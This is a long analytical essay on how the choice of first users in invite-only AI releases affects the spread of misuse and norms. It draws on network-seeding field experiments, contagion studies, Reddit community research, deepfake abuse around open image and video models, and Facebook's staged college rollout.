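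Kim, Hwong and colleagues (2015) randomised how first users were chosen in *Social network targeting to maximise population behaviour change*. They took multivitamins, and chlorine for purifying water, to 32 villages in rural Honduras with 5,773 participants. Each product went first to 5 percent of a village. In nine villages these first users were random residents, in nine they were the residents others had named most often as contacts, and in nine they were friends of random residents. Each first user got the product and four tickets to pass on, and anyone who redeemed a ticket at a local shop got four more tickets. A decade later, OpenAI also gave each new Sora user four invitations.

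Choosing a random person's friend takes advantage of the "friendship paradox", which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. This happens because popular people are on many other people's lists of friends. Imagine a village of five, in which one woman knows everybody and the other four know only her. A random draw picks her 20 percent of the time. Drawing a random villager and then one of that villager's friends picks her 80 percent of the time, and the researchers don't need a map of the network to do it. (Epidemiologists have used the same trick to spot outbreaks early.)

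| First users | Vitamin tickets redeemed | Chlorine tickets redeemed |
|---|---|---|
| Random residents | 66.2% | 55.6% |
| Friends of random residents | 74.3% | 54.5% |
| Most popular residents | 61.0% | 55.9% |

Vitamins spread furthest when the first users were friends of random residents, and least when they were the most popular residents. Kim and colleagues suspect that popular people tend to be friends with each other, so their tickets stayed within the same group. For chlorine, the choice of first users made no detectable difference. Villagers already thought well of vitamins and only had to swallow them, but they knew chlorine as something for washing clothes, and purifying water with it takes several steps.

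Even the result for vitamins is less certain than it looks. Kim and colleagues put the advantage of friends over random residents at 12.2 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 6.9 to 17.9. As Chin and colleagues note, that interval assumes that people in the same village redeem tickets independently, although the experiment was meant to study how they influence each other. The effective sample size may be closer to 32, the number of villages, than to 5,773, the number of people. Chance also blurred the comparison, because in three of the eight villages that got random seeds for one product and friends for the other, the random seeds were the more popular group.

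The advantage was smaller in a much larger trial in Honduras. *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports on 24,702 people in 176 villages. Health workers visited chosen households monthly for 22 months to give advice about pregnancy and young children. The researchers varied how they chose households and the share they chose, from none to all, and measured 117 kinds of knowledge, attitude and practice.

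Choosing friends was discernibly more efficient than choosing at random on 34 of the 117 measures, where it got the same result across the village with about 7 percentage points fewer households. When the researchers accounted for which households actually received most of the visits, choosing friends did better on 93 measures, but by only about 3 points. The advantage was largest when they visited 5 or 10 percent of households, and it necessarily vanished as they approached 100 percent. So the choice of first users matters most when there are few of them, as is usual in an invite-only release.

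The choice mattered more among farmers in Malawi. *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?* (Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues, 2021) studied pit planting, a way of growing maize that can raise yields in dry areas. Few Malawians knew the method. Government advisers trained two farmers in each of 200 villages. In a quarter of the villages, the advisers picked the farmers as they normally would. In another quarter, the researchers picked two farmers who were central in the village's social network. In the rest, the researchers picked either one central and one more remote farmer, or two who lived near each other.

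After three years, about 11 percent of farmers used pit planting in the villages with two central seeds. The share was 3 percentage points lower where the advisers had chosen the seeds, a gap that was statistically significant in the second year but not in the third. The villages differed more clearly in whether pit planting spread at all. In 45 percent of the villages where the advisers had chosen the seeds, nobody except the two trained farmers had taken it up after three years. The chance that at least one other farmer would take it up was 56 percent higher with two central seeds.

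The advisers knew things that the researchers didn't, such as which farmers were keen. AI developers are in a similar position when they pick partners they know and trust. The Malawi result suggests that even when the first users are chosen sensibly in this way, a practice can fail to spread beyond them. The developer would then learn very little about how it spreads.

### A few more people at random

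Mapping a network is expensive and may not be worth the money. Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi (2025), in *Just a Few Seeds More*, studied a standard model of how news spreads, in which each person who hears something gets one chance to pass it on to each contact. They found that starting with a few more people, chosen at random, usually spreads the news further than choosing the first people perfectly. In the remaining cases, even a perfect choice doesn't spread the news very far.

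A short calculation shows why. Let d be the average number of contacts a person has, and c the chance of passing the news to any one of them, so that cd is roughly the number of people each person tells. If cd is 1 or less, the news dies out. If cd is more than 1, and contacts form at random, there is one large cluster of people who would all hear the news as soon as any of them did. Its share of the population, z, satisfies:

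z = 1 − e^(−cd × z)

When each person tells 1.5 others on average, z is about 0.58, so a random seed has a 58 percent chance of belonging to the cluster. The chance that at least one of x random seeds belongs to it is 1 − (1 − z)^x, which is 93 percent with three seeds and 99 percent with five. Someone with a perfect map of the network could reach the cluster with a single seed, but would gain little from adding more.

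In a 2018 draft of their paper, Akbarpour and colleagues simulated a network of 1,000 people with the same value of cd. Seven random seeds reached at least 95 percent as many people as the five best seeds, which were chosen with advance knowledge of who would talk to whom. The result also held in networks where a few people have an enormous number of contacts. A random draw will probably miss these people but is likely to include somebody who knows them.

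Random seeds do less well when time is short. In simulations on Indian village networks, matching well-placed seeds took fewer than nine extra random seeds over three or more rounds of conversation. Over one or two rounds it took more, though still fewer than 15. An invite-only stage may last only a few weeks. The choice of first users may therefore have little effect on how many people eventually learn a trick, but a larger effect on whether the developer notices it before the wide release.

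Beaman and colleagues say the result about random seeds requires that one contact is enough to persuade someone, that people talk often, and that the behaviour has plenty of time to spread. They think one contact was not enough in Malawi, because many farmers wanted to learn from more than one person before digging up their fields. Akbarpour and colleagues agree that random seeding does badly when people wait for several of their contacts to act. Two random villagers are unlikely to have many friends in common, so hardly anyone hears from both.

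Chin and colleagues offer a way to estimate, from an experiment with randomly picked seeds, how another method of picking them would have done. A random draw will sometimes pick the people the other method would have favoured, and researchers can give those cases more weight. In the village of five, the popular woman has a 20 percent chance of being picked by random draw and an 80 percent chance by the friend method. With many such villages with random seeds, researchers would give a weight of 4 (80 ÷ 20) to each village where the draw picked her. Every other villager has a 20 percent chance by random draw and a 5 percent chance by the friend method, so each village where the draw picked one of them would get a weight of a quarter (5 ÷ 20).

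In some of their analyses, this helped as much as making the sample more than four times larger. An AI developer that admitted people from a waiting list by lottery could use the same method to estimate what would have happened if it had favoured, say, people with many followers. The method can't be used to estimate the effect of starting with a group that had no chance of being chosen. This limits what can be learned from the village trial in Malawi, where only a handful of pairs of farmers could have become seeds in any village, and from a preview for 20 hand-picked companies.

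### One contact or several

In simple contagion, one contact is enough to pass something on, such as a piece of news. In complex contagion, people need encouragement from several contacts, usually because the behaviour is demanding, risky or disapproved of. Having two contacts helps in both cases. If each contact alone has a 10 percent chance of persuading somebody, at least one of two contacts will succeed 19 percent of the time (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), even if hearing it twice has no extra effect. Contagion is complex only if two contacts succeed more often than that.

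The standard experiment is sociologist Damon Centola's *The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (2010). Centola recruited 1,528 people to an online health community and gave each of them anonymous "health buddies". In some networks, a person's buddies were also each other's buddies. In others, Centola assigned buddies at random, so a person's buddies were seldom connected to each other. Everyone in a given trial had the same number of buddies and received a message whenever one of them registered for a health forum.

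Registration spread further and faster in the clustered networks, reaching about 54 percent of people, compared with 38 percent in the random ones. People were more likely to register after messages about several buddies than after a message about one. Theory predicts the opposite for simple contagion, because many messages in a clustered network go to people who have already heard.

Later work suggests that clustering helps less often than this experiment might imply. Wan, Riedl and Lazer (2024), in *Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off*, describe a trade-off between reach and reinforcement. Suppose two friends start doing something new, and each has five other contacts. If their contacts don't overlap, ten people hear about it, each from one friend. In Wan and colleagues' clustered network, only six people hear about it, but four of them hear from both friends. The table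 uses invented chances of persuasion to show how many people, on average, would copy the two friends straight away.

| Chance that the first contact persuades | Chance that the second does, if the first failed | Copiers, separate contacts | Copiers, overlapping contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 40% | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| 5% | 40% | 0.5 | 1.8 |

The separate contacts do slightly better in the first row, which is simple contagion, and in the second, even though the second contact is more persuasive than the first in that row. The overlapping contacts do clearly better only in the third row, where one contact almost never persuades anybody. Wan and colleagues ran the process to its end for a wide range of chances of persuasion. Under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks beat random ones by at least 5 percent in only 22 percent of cases.

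Centola's result and these simulations are compatible. People may well be unlikely to register for a health forum with strangers after a single message, but that doesn't mean every behaviour with some social pressure behind it needs a tight group of friends to spread.

The field trials are fairly consistent with this. In Malawi, after the researchers controlled for farmers' positions in the network, those who knew both trained farmers were more likely to learn about pit planting and adopt it than those who knew only one. Beaman and colleagues acknowledge that complex contagion is hard to separate from other reasons why two central farmers might help. In the larger Honduran trial, knowledge spread more readily than practices, but having health workers visit a larger share of households did more to spread practices than knowledge.

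Complex contagion may also help explain why the most popular people can be poor choices as first users. Hsiao and Christakis (2026), in *The Influence "Paradox"*, simulated networks of 100 people with an average of seven contacts each, and gave a new behaviour to the ten best-connected. Everyone else would adopt it once 15 percent of their contacts had. The whole population adopted it when contacts were spread at random, but only slightly more than half did when contacts were concentrated on a few people, because those people's followers had few links with each other and could not encourage one another.

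Hsiao and Christakis then studied the villages where Kim and colleagues had started with the most popular residents. Chlorine did worse in villages whose ties were concentrated on a few people, but vitamins did not. With only nine villages for each product, this is suggestive at best. Still, it is a reason to doubt that early access for a well-known video creator will make a contested practice normal. The creator's followers may all see the same clip without hearing about it from anyone they know.

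A developer that doesn't know which kind of contagion it is dealing with could run an experiment to find out. *Complex Contagion in Social Networks* (Lee, Lazer and Riedl, 2025) describes a nationwide marketing experiment that randomly exposed people to either one or two friends whom the researchers had encouraged to share a mobile data coupon. An AI company could do the same with a harmless new feature. It shouldn't do so with a harmful one, so it would have to guess how far the result applied to misuse.

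### From vitamins to misuse

Nearly all of these studies measured the spread of things that were good for people, or that the researchers believed were good. None measured misuse. Their results are still relevant to misuse, but some apply better than others.

The difference between simple and complex contagion probably applies to misuse too, because it depends on how many people it takes to persuade somebody, not on whether the behaviour is good. Many jailbreaks are text that anyone can paste into a chatbot. Suppose each person who shares one shows it to 200 followers, and 1 percent of those followers share it in the same way. Then cd is 2, and in the simple random network the jailbreak eventually reaches about 80 percent of people. If three random users each discovered it separately, it would have a 99 percent chance of spreading this far. If only one follower in 400 shared it, it would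 die out wherever it started. In both cases, the developer's choice of first users would make little difference to how far it spread.

Some misuse depends more on peer approval. A teenager may be reluctant to make a humiliating video of a classmate, but may do it once several friends have made one and everybody laughed. The choice of first users could matter a lot for this kind of misuse, and a trial could mislead the developer in either direction. The practice may never start among invited users who are strangers to each other, then spread after wide release, beginning in the first school where four friends all have the app. It may also become common in a trial with a close group of friends, then fail to spread among people who find it cruel. Experiments on norms address more directly whether such habits last.

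Some misuse hardly spreads from person to person. A fraudster doesn't need a friend's example to see that a chatbot could write convincing emails. If many people would think of the same misuse independently, seeding experiments are little help in predicting how common it will become.

The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. People in the larger Honduran trial had about eight close contacts per household. On social media, a recommendation system can show a clip to a million strangers in an afternoon, which makes anything that spreads by simple contagion even less dependent on who posted it first. The seeds in the trials also wanted to spread the word, and the researchers gave them tickets, training or instructions to help. Somebody with a profitable jailbreak may prefer not to publicise it. It may then circulate only in closed groups, where trust between members matters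 more and the developer has less visibility.

Another difference is that AI developers try to stop misuse, whereas nobody in Honduras was trying to stop people from taking vitamins. Blocking a jailbreak quickly shortens the time during which each user can influence others. Simulations by Wan and colleagues suggest that shortening this time hinders spread on every kind of network and makes the shape of the network matter more to how far a behaviour spreads. So the choice of first users may matter more for jailbreaks that the developer can fix quickly than for those it can't.

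Well-connected people may also matter more for stopping misuse than for starting it. Akbarpour and colleagues note that when the aim is to limit spread, as with a vaccine, reaching the people at the centre of the network can be essential. A developer that wants to slow the spread of a jailbreak might therefore do well to look first at the most-followed accounts sharing it, even if keeping those accounts out of the original trial would have helped little.

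### Invitations that travel between friends

In all of these experiments, the researchers chose the seeds and then watched how the behaviour spread. In many invite-only releases, the first users also choose the next ones, so the developer's first choice can affect both who joins and what those people do.

The best evidence on this comes from LinkedIn. Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2015), in *Global Diffusion via Cascading Invitations*, studied how it grew to 332 million members. A large share of them had joined through chains of invitations, in which invited members went on to invite others. These chains grew over much longer periods than the bursts of sharing that researchers usually study online.

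The researchers were particularly interested in homophily, the tendency of people to have ties with others like themselves. People tend to invite colleagues from their own country and line of work, but the researchers found that people along a whole chain of invitations were more alike than the resemblance between inviters and invitees would suggest. To take an invented figure, if 90 percent of new members came from the same country as the person who invited them, and the exceptions were random, only about 48 percent of chains would stay in one country for seven steps (0.9^7). The researchers compared the real chains with a more careful estimate of this kind.

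This is a problem for a developer that hopes to get a more typical set of users just by letting a trial grow. If Sora's first 1,000 users had been mostly young Californians who worked in technology, the next 100,000 might have been similar. The design effect for groups of five friends would then be too low, because people several invitations apart would also resemble each other. Adding people at random from a waiting list, as well as by invitation, would probably bring in new kinds of user sooner. However, the LinkedIn study was not an experiment, and people may invite different contacts to a professional network than to a video app.

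Inviting some people first also makes others wait. In the autumn of 2014, all 4,494 undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology could claim $100 worth of the digital currency Bitcoin. Christian Catalini and Catherine Tucker, who describe the experiment in *When Early Adopters Don't Adopt* (2017), made some students, chosen at random, wait about two weeks longer than others. They were most interested in natural early adopters, whom they identified as the students who had signed up fastest.

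Natural early adopters who had to wait a short time while other students got their Bitcoin were more likely to cash it in and give up the technology. The effect was stronger where the delay was more visible to the people around them, which led Catalini and Tucker to suggest that these students valued being first. When they dropped out, the students around them also became less likely to keep using Bitcoin, even those who had not been especially keen to begin with.

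If a developer leaves enthusiasts on a waiting list and they lose interest, it could miss the misuse they would have discovered, both in the trial and after the wide release. Some enthusiasts persist, though. The members of the private chat group that Anthropic left out of Mythos Preview got in anyway.

The MIT students had little use for Bitcoin in 2014 and could turn it into cash at once, so their response to a delay does not show that delays drive away misusers in general. A criminal who wants to use a model to break into computers cares more about what it can do than about being among the first to have it. A delay could therefore put off some of the curious people who would have found and reported problems, while the criminals wait.

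## Do the first users set norms that last?

A norm is a shared sense of what people in a group do and approve of, and it can outlast any single method of misuse. If the first people on a video app treat humiliating clips as a joke, later arrivals may assume the app is meant for such clips, even after the developer has blocked the original ones.

### Student campaigns in 56 schools

*Changing climates of conflict* (Paluck, Shepherd and Aronow, 2016), the best-known field experiment on this question, tested whether a few students could change the norms of a whole school. It covered 56 public middle schools in New Jersey, with 24,191 students, and randomly assigned 28 of the schools to a year-long programme against bullying and other conflict. Before the random assignment, students at every school named up to ten others they had chosen to spend time with in the last few weeks.

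In each of the 28 schools, an algorithm selected about 15 percent of the students. The researchers invited a random half of them to take part, an average of 26 students per school (Paluck and colleagues 2020, notes to the data). Some of those invited were "social referents", students in the top tenth of their school by the number of others who had named them. By chance, some schools had more invited referents than others, so the researchers could test whether referents made a difference.

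In *The development and pilot testing of an adolescent bullying intervention in Indonesia* (Bowes, Aryani and colleagues, 2019), researchers helped students run a campaign about problems the students had picked themselves. The students wrote slogans, put up posters with their own photos beside them, and gave orange wristbands to schoolmates they saw being friendly or calming a conflict.

Schools with the programme had about 25 percent fewer disciplinary reports of conflict over the year than schools without it. Paluck and colleagues originally reported 30 percent but lowered the figure in a *Correction* (2018). They also noted that the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level, so chance could plausibly explain it. Only 49 of the schools supplied disciplinary records.

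The drop was larger in schools where more of the campaigners were social referents. Paluck argues that this is because people work out what is normal partly by watching others, and referents are the students others watch most. In the Honduran villages, the most popular residents were the least effective first users for vitamins, perhaps because their tickets stayed among their friends. A norm may still spread beyond a popular student's friends, since other students can see what that student puts on a poster.

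It seems to have been easier to change what students said than what they did. Chattopadhyay, Imai and Zubizarreta (2023) reanalysed the data student by student in *Design-based inference for generalized network experiments with stochastic interventions*. Taking part made students 14 percentage points more likely to wear an anti-conflict wristband and 7 points more likely to talk about conflict. If only a student's closest eligible friend took part, the increases were about 3 and 4 points, and chance could explain both. Neither the students' own participation nor their friends' had a detectable effect on the number of conflicts.

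The reanalysis also estimated what would happen if a larger share of the referents took part. Awareness of conflict tended to rise, but the number of conflicts did not fall. This leaves the evidence for an effect on behaviour fairly weak, though it doesn't refute the original result, because comparing students by who took part could miss a change in climate that affected everyone in a school.

Bowes and colleagues adapted the programme for Indonesia and added training for teachers. Bullying fell in a first, non-randomised pilot with four schools. But in a randomised pilot with eight schools and 5,517 students, bullying rose both in the schools with the programme and in those without it.

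It is also unclear how long the new norms lasted in New Jersey. In *One potential solution to bullying* (2016), Paluck says she could see them reverting if the schools did nothing more, partly because new students arrive every year. In a school with four year groups, only a quarter of the students who saw the campaign would still be there three years later. An AI product's user base can change much faster. DALL·E 2 went from 200 users to 1.5 million in about five months.

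### Early downloads and early votes

Early users can also influence later ones without meeting them, through counts of likes, views or downloads. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much this matters by repeating the same process with separate groups of people. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly split the rest among eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.

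All eight worlds started with the same songs, zero downloads and similar people, yet different songs became hits. Popular songs also led the rest by more than they did among visitors who couldn't see the download counts. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

Quality still mattered. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among visitors who chose without seeing the counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could end up with almost any result.

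If misuse works in a similar way, some kinds will become popular no matter who the first users are, because they are easy and many people enjoy them, while others will fail even if the first users are enthusiastic. The first users would matter most for misuse with moderate appeal, and mainly on products that show people what others are doing. Sora was one such product, and fake police footage was popular in its feed within a day. Until someone posts a screenshot, a person using a chatbot alone is more like the visitors who saw no download counts.

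False popularity can also become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts inverted the download counts, so that the least popular songs appeared the most popular, and observed 12,207 new visitors. Most songs then moved towards their false rank. The best songs eventually recovered, but people downloaded fewer songs overall. A bad start can therefore distort a community's habits for a while and put some people off without permanently hiding what most of them like.

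One early vote can have a lasting effect. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) worked with a news site where readers could vote comments up or down. Over five months they randomly manipulated the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. An artificial up-vote made later readers 32 percent more likely to rate the comment positively and raised final scores by 25 percent on average.

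An artificial down-vote had no such lasting effect. Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, explains that some readers followed it and others corrected it, so the two responses cancelled out. If people treat videos the way these readers treated comments, early approval would help a cruel clip more than early disapproval would hurt it. But voting up a stranger's comment takes almost no effort and embarrasses nobody, so people may be slower to follow the crowd when they would have to make such a clip themselves.

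### How many people can overturn a convention

Whether any habit the first users establish will last depends partly on how hard it is for later users to replace. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, put 194 people in ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, and both members of a pair suggested a name for the person in a photograph. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

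The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 percent, the new name didn't catch on. A few participants switched but later went back, and by the last round only 6 percent of non-confederates, on average, were using it. In the five groups where confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, most of the other participants adopted the new name, and in some groups all of them did. One pair of groups differed by a single confederate, and the new name caught on only in the group with the extra one.

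Centola and colleagues explain this with a model in which people remember their last few partners, about 12 in this experiment, and choose the name most of them used, because that name would have earned them the most. The table below shows how often more than half of a person's last 12 partners would have used the new name if partners were drawn at random.

| Share of the group using the new name | Chance that most of the last 12 partners used it |
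|---|---|
| 15% | 0.07% |
| 25% | 1.4% |
| 35% | 8.5% |

At 15 percent, almost nobody has a reason to switch, but at 25 percent people have one about 20 times as often, and each switch makes others more likely to switch. Above some threshold, people switch faster than they switch back. In the model, this threshold is higher when people have longer memories, but it stays well below half.

Centola and colleagues stress that 25 percent is not a universal threshold. Their participants had no attachment to either name, whereas people often care about real customs. Ehret, Constantino and colleagues argue in *Group identities can undermine social tipping after intervention* that people may also resist a change they associate with a rival group.

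In an invite-only release, such a reversal is more likely to come from a group that arrives together with strong habits from somewhere else than from a large intake of ordinary newcomers. If an app with 1,000 users admits 334 more on one day, the newcomers make up a quarter of the total, but most newcomers look around and adapt, which the confederates never did.

The experiment also paid people to agree with each other, so its result is more relevant to misuse that people commit partly for an audience than to fraud. Centola and colleagues mention bullying in teenagers' chat groups as a possible application, but they did not test it.

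### When newcomers outnumber the founders

Every September, new university students got access to Usenet, an early network of online discussion groups, and annoyed the regulars by breaking customs they didn't know about. Over time, the students learned the customs or left. In September 1993, the internet provider America Online gave all its members access, and the newcomers overwhelmed the old customs for good. This became known as the "Eternal September".

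Later communities have often done better. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) studied ten communities on Reddit, a large discussion site, that administrators added in 2013 and 2014 to the set every new user joined automatically. One of them, NotTheOnion, grew from about 240,000 subscribers to more than three million in a year, so its earlier members made up at most 8 percent of the total.

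The researchers analysed more than 45 million comments. The average comment's score (up-votes minus down-votes) fell by about 0.35 points in the first six months. Over the next year it rose to 0.3 points above its old level. The share of comments complaining about bad posts fell slightly, and the communities' language did not become more like that of the rest of Reddit.

These figures probably make the founders' customs look somewhat more durable than they were. Newcomers vote too, so higher scores could mean that they liked what other newcomers wrote. A larger audience also casts more votes, which can raise a comment's score even if the comment is no better. The administrators may also have picked communities that were already running well. The finding about language is more persuasive, because the communities kept to their own subjects even though most of their members were new.

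Moderation seems to have helped. Scores were about 0.6 points higher in months when a community had deleted more than roughly 10 percent of its comments. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill (2016), in *Surviving an "Eternal September"*, reached a similar conclusion from interviews with members of NoSleep, a horror fiction community and one of the ten that Lin and colleagues studied. Kiene and colleagues credit NoSleep's survival to leaders who enforced the rules consistently, ordinary members who helped with moderation, and software for voting and for catching rule-breaking posts.

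An experiment on Reddit's science community, which had 13.5 million subscribers, supports this more directly. For 29 days, researchers posted the rules at the top of some discussions and not others, without the moderators knowing which, and tracked first-time commenters. CivilServant's *Posting Rules in Science Discussions Prevents Problems & Increases Participation* reports that more newcomers joined in, and that they behaved better, where they could see the rules. These newcomers could learn the founders' customs by reading them instead of by watching others.

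A tiny group of first users can have a lasting influence on a product's norms if each wave of newcomers copies the one before closely enough. Suppose the first 200 users all follow some practice, the number of users then doubles 13 times, to about 1.6 million, and existing users keep their habits. If the newcomers in each doubling are 90 percent as likely as existing users to follow the practice, the share who follow it falls by 5 percent with each doubling, and about 51 percent of users still follow it at the end (0.95^13). If newcomers are only half as likely to follow it, about 2 percent do (0.75^13). The 90 percent and one-half figures are invented for illustration.

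Reddit's communities were open to anyone before they grew, so nobody picked their first members. Bluesky, a social network that admitted people by invitation until February 2024, is a closer parallel to an invite-only AI release. But no one can compare it with a version of Bluesky that started with different people.

### Where AI misuse takes shape

The clearest record of a misuse practice forming around AI concerns sexual images of real people made without their consent. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces this practice through two image generators released four months apart.

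OpenAI kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers. It removed explicit images from the training data and filtered both users' requests and the resulting pictures. Researchers later got some explicit images past these filters, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no large-scale use of DALL·E 2 to make sexual images of particular people.

Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion in August 2022, after training it on loosely filtered web data that included pornography. The release came with a licence and a filter for explicit images, but anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off. Within months, communities had formed to make non-consensual images, share ways around safety measures and distribute specialised versions of the model. New software also made it much easier to depict private individuals as well as celebrities.

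Reports involving generative AI to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024. The reports cover different kinds of child sexual exploitation, including guides to grooming, and some of the rise may reflect greater awareness.

OpenAI had asked DALL·E 2's first users not to share realistic faces. The filters are a simpler explanation for later users' restraint than a norm set by those first users, because the filters also applied to the many later users who had never met them.

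Stability AI also ran a limited beta test of Stable Diffusion before the release. Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the test had included attempts to produce non-consensual sexual images. They attribute the later misuse to open weights, training data and weak safeguards, and do not trace it to the beta testers.

Some of the people involved had been active for years. Tools for "undressing" people in photographs became more common from 2017, partly because online communities devoted to synthetic pornography built and shared software. For these people, Stable Diffusion was a better tool for something they already wanted to do. They were much like the committed group that joins with strong habits from elsewhere, but they didn't need to win over Stable Diffusion's other users because they could download the model and carry on in their own forums.

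Kamachee and colleagues see the same pattern emerging with video. They searched AI art forums on Reddit for ten popular families of open-weight video models and counted the hits for each. Alibaba's Wan 2.x accounted for 40 percent of the search hits on three forums for sexual content and 16 percent on three general forums. LTX-Video accounted for less than 1 percent on the sexual forums and 11 percent on the general ones.

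The counts are a rough measure because they cover all sexual content, most of which may not depict real people. Kamachee and colleagues assume that this total is a reasonable guide to the abusive part. Results also varied between sites. On the model-sharing site Civitai and an archive of its material, LTX-Video turned up more than twice as often in searches for explicit models as in searches for other models.

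To explain the concentration on a few models, Kamachee and colleagues emphasise developers' choices, such as leaving explicit material in the training data and publishing the weights without adequate safeguards. Early users may also have contributed. Once some people have adapted a model for explicit content and written instructions, the next person has a good reason to choose the same model, much as visitors to the music site chose songs that others had already downloaded. The counts can't separate these explanations, because a model that is easy to misuse will also attract early users who adapt it.

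Even if early users did have this influence, they chose themselves after the weights were public, without an invitation. This is a serious problem for the idea that a developer's first invited network shapes later misuse. People who badly want to misuse a system often belong to a network already and bring its habits with them. Vetting can keep them out of a trial, but it doesn't change those habits before wide release.

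No published experiment appears to have randomised who first received an AI system and then tracked misuse, so the argument that first users set lasting norms relies on analogy. The argument is reasonably strong for misuse that people do for fun, in front of others, on a product that displays what is popular. The music and voting experiments show that early choices can influence later ones under roughly those conditions, and the Reddit studies suggest that a community can keep its character after many new members join. The argument is weak for fraud, hacking and sexual abuse, because the people who commit them have their own motives and often their own forums.

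Sora's first weeks are probably the best candidate for a case of first users influencing later ones, but even that evidence is ambiguous. Fake police footage and clips of dead celebrities may have caught on because the first users liked them. They may also have caught on regardless of who came first, just as the best songs did well in nearly every world. If OpenAI had opened several separate feeds to similar groups of people, it could have seen whether the same jokes became popular in all of them.

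The evidence that first users set lasting norms is weak, so a developer who sees little misuse in an invite-only trial can't count on that group to make later users behave well. It would be safer to expect people who already have a use in mind to keep their habits when they join, and to rely on filters and enforced rules that apply to them from their first day.

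## Which harms stay hidden until a system is widely used?

Filters and rules work only against harms that the developer has thought of. Inviting more people helps find others. If a harm doesn't appear in a trial, the rule of three puts a lower upper limit on its rate when the trial is larger. But even a large preview can miss some harms. Some take months to develop, so a preview of a few weeks ends too early. Others appear only when a large share of a community uses the system, as when so many pupils have a chatbot that a school can no longer set essays as homework. Still others fall on people who don't use the product, so the developer's user records don't show them.

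A single harm can belong to all three groups, and many of these harms aren't misuse. A student who becomes miserable comparing photos, or an applicant who gets help with a cover letter, breaks no rule and intends no harm.

### Facebook's release, college by college

The best-studied example is Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004, then at one college after another, and to the general public in September 2006. To join, students needed an email address from a college that Facebook had already reached, so in effect the company invited whole colleges. It expanded gradually because it had limited server capacity, wanted to seem exclusive, and wanted its users to know each other offline, but apparently not because it was looking for harm.

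Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, used the dates when Facebook opened at different colleges to estimate its effect on students' mental health. They found dates for 775 colleges, mostly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which used to list the newest colleges. Their mental health data came from a survey that the American College Health Association ran twice a year, independently of Facebook. The data included more than 430,000 responses from 2000 to 2008, during which the questions stayed the same.

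Suppose that 28 percent of students at one college show signs of depression before Facebook arrives, and 31 percent do afterwards (these percentages are invented). A worse job market, for example, could also cause that rise, so the researchers look at a college that doesn't have Facebook yet. If the share there goes from 25 to 26 percent over the same period, 1 percentage point of the rise at the first college probably reflects something that affected students everywhere. The remaining 2 points are the estimated effect of Facebook. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Because it compares changes, it doesn't matter if one college always has more depressed students than the other. But it assumes that without Facebook, the share would have changed by the same amount at both colleges.

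The comparison is more convincing because Facebook opened at different colleges on different dates. If it had opened everywhere on one day, anything else that happened that term could explain a rise. In *A Causal Link Between Facebook and Mental Health*, Makarin told Hendrix (2023) that another cause would have had to reach the same colleges on the same schedule.

Braghieri and colleagues found that Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. They calculate that this is equivalent to depression rising from 25 to 27 percent of students. The effect grew with time, and after five terms with Facebook, students were about 32 percent more likely to have a recent diagnosis of depression. Students also came to believe that their peers drank more, although reported drinking changed much less. The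 researchers think that students compared their own lives with the flattering versions they saw online.

The most serious objection is that the colleges were too different to compare. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, considers the design better than most research on social media but isn't convinced by the result. Eckles, who once worked for Facebook, points out that the site reached elite universities first and many community colleges last. Students in the first group already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. If depression had risen by a tenth everywhere, a college that started at 30 percent would have gained 3 points and one that started at 20 percent would have gained 2. The extra point would then have looked like an effect of Facebook.

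The result also depends on including both the first and last groups of colleges to get Facebook. Without the first group, the estimate falls to 0.059 (standard error 0.040), a result that chance could explain. Without the last group, the estimate also loses statistical significance. Braghieri and colleagues replied that the first group had Facebook the longest and may have included more vulnerable students, so leaving it out would lower the estimate even if the effect were real.

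A second analysis compares students who took the survey at the same college at the same time but had been exposed to Facebook for different lengths of time because they started college in different years. This avoids comparing Harvard with community colleges. Longer exposure was again associated with worse mental health, though Eckles notes that this approach also has weaknesses. The evidence for some harm is fairly good, but the size of the harm is uncertain. The Facebook of 2004 also had no feed of posts and no algorithm to rank them.

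Facebook's limited release therefore contained evidence about a slow harm, and opening everywhere at once would have destroyed most of it. The health survey was already running and Facebook was publishing the list of colleges, so in principle somebody could have made a rough version of the comparison before the site opened to the public in September 2006. But apparently nobody was looking, and the study didn't appear in a journal until November 2022.

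This comparison would have been harder to make in 2006, because Facebook had reached the vast majority of American colleges by the end of 2005, leaving few without it. When the researchers track the effect term by term, it shows up clearly with statistical methods published since 2020 but not with the older standard method.

A small preview could not have detected Facebook's effect on depression among students. A quarter of students were depressed without Facebook, so no single case would stand out as a result of it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 25 to 27 percent, a simple comparison needs about 7,500 people with access and 7,500 without. It needs more if those people are clustered in groups, as students are.

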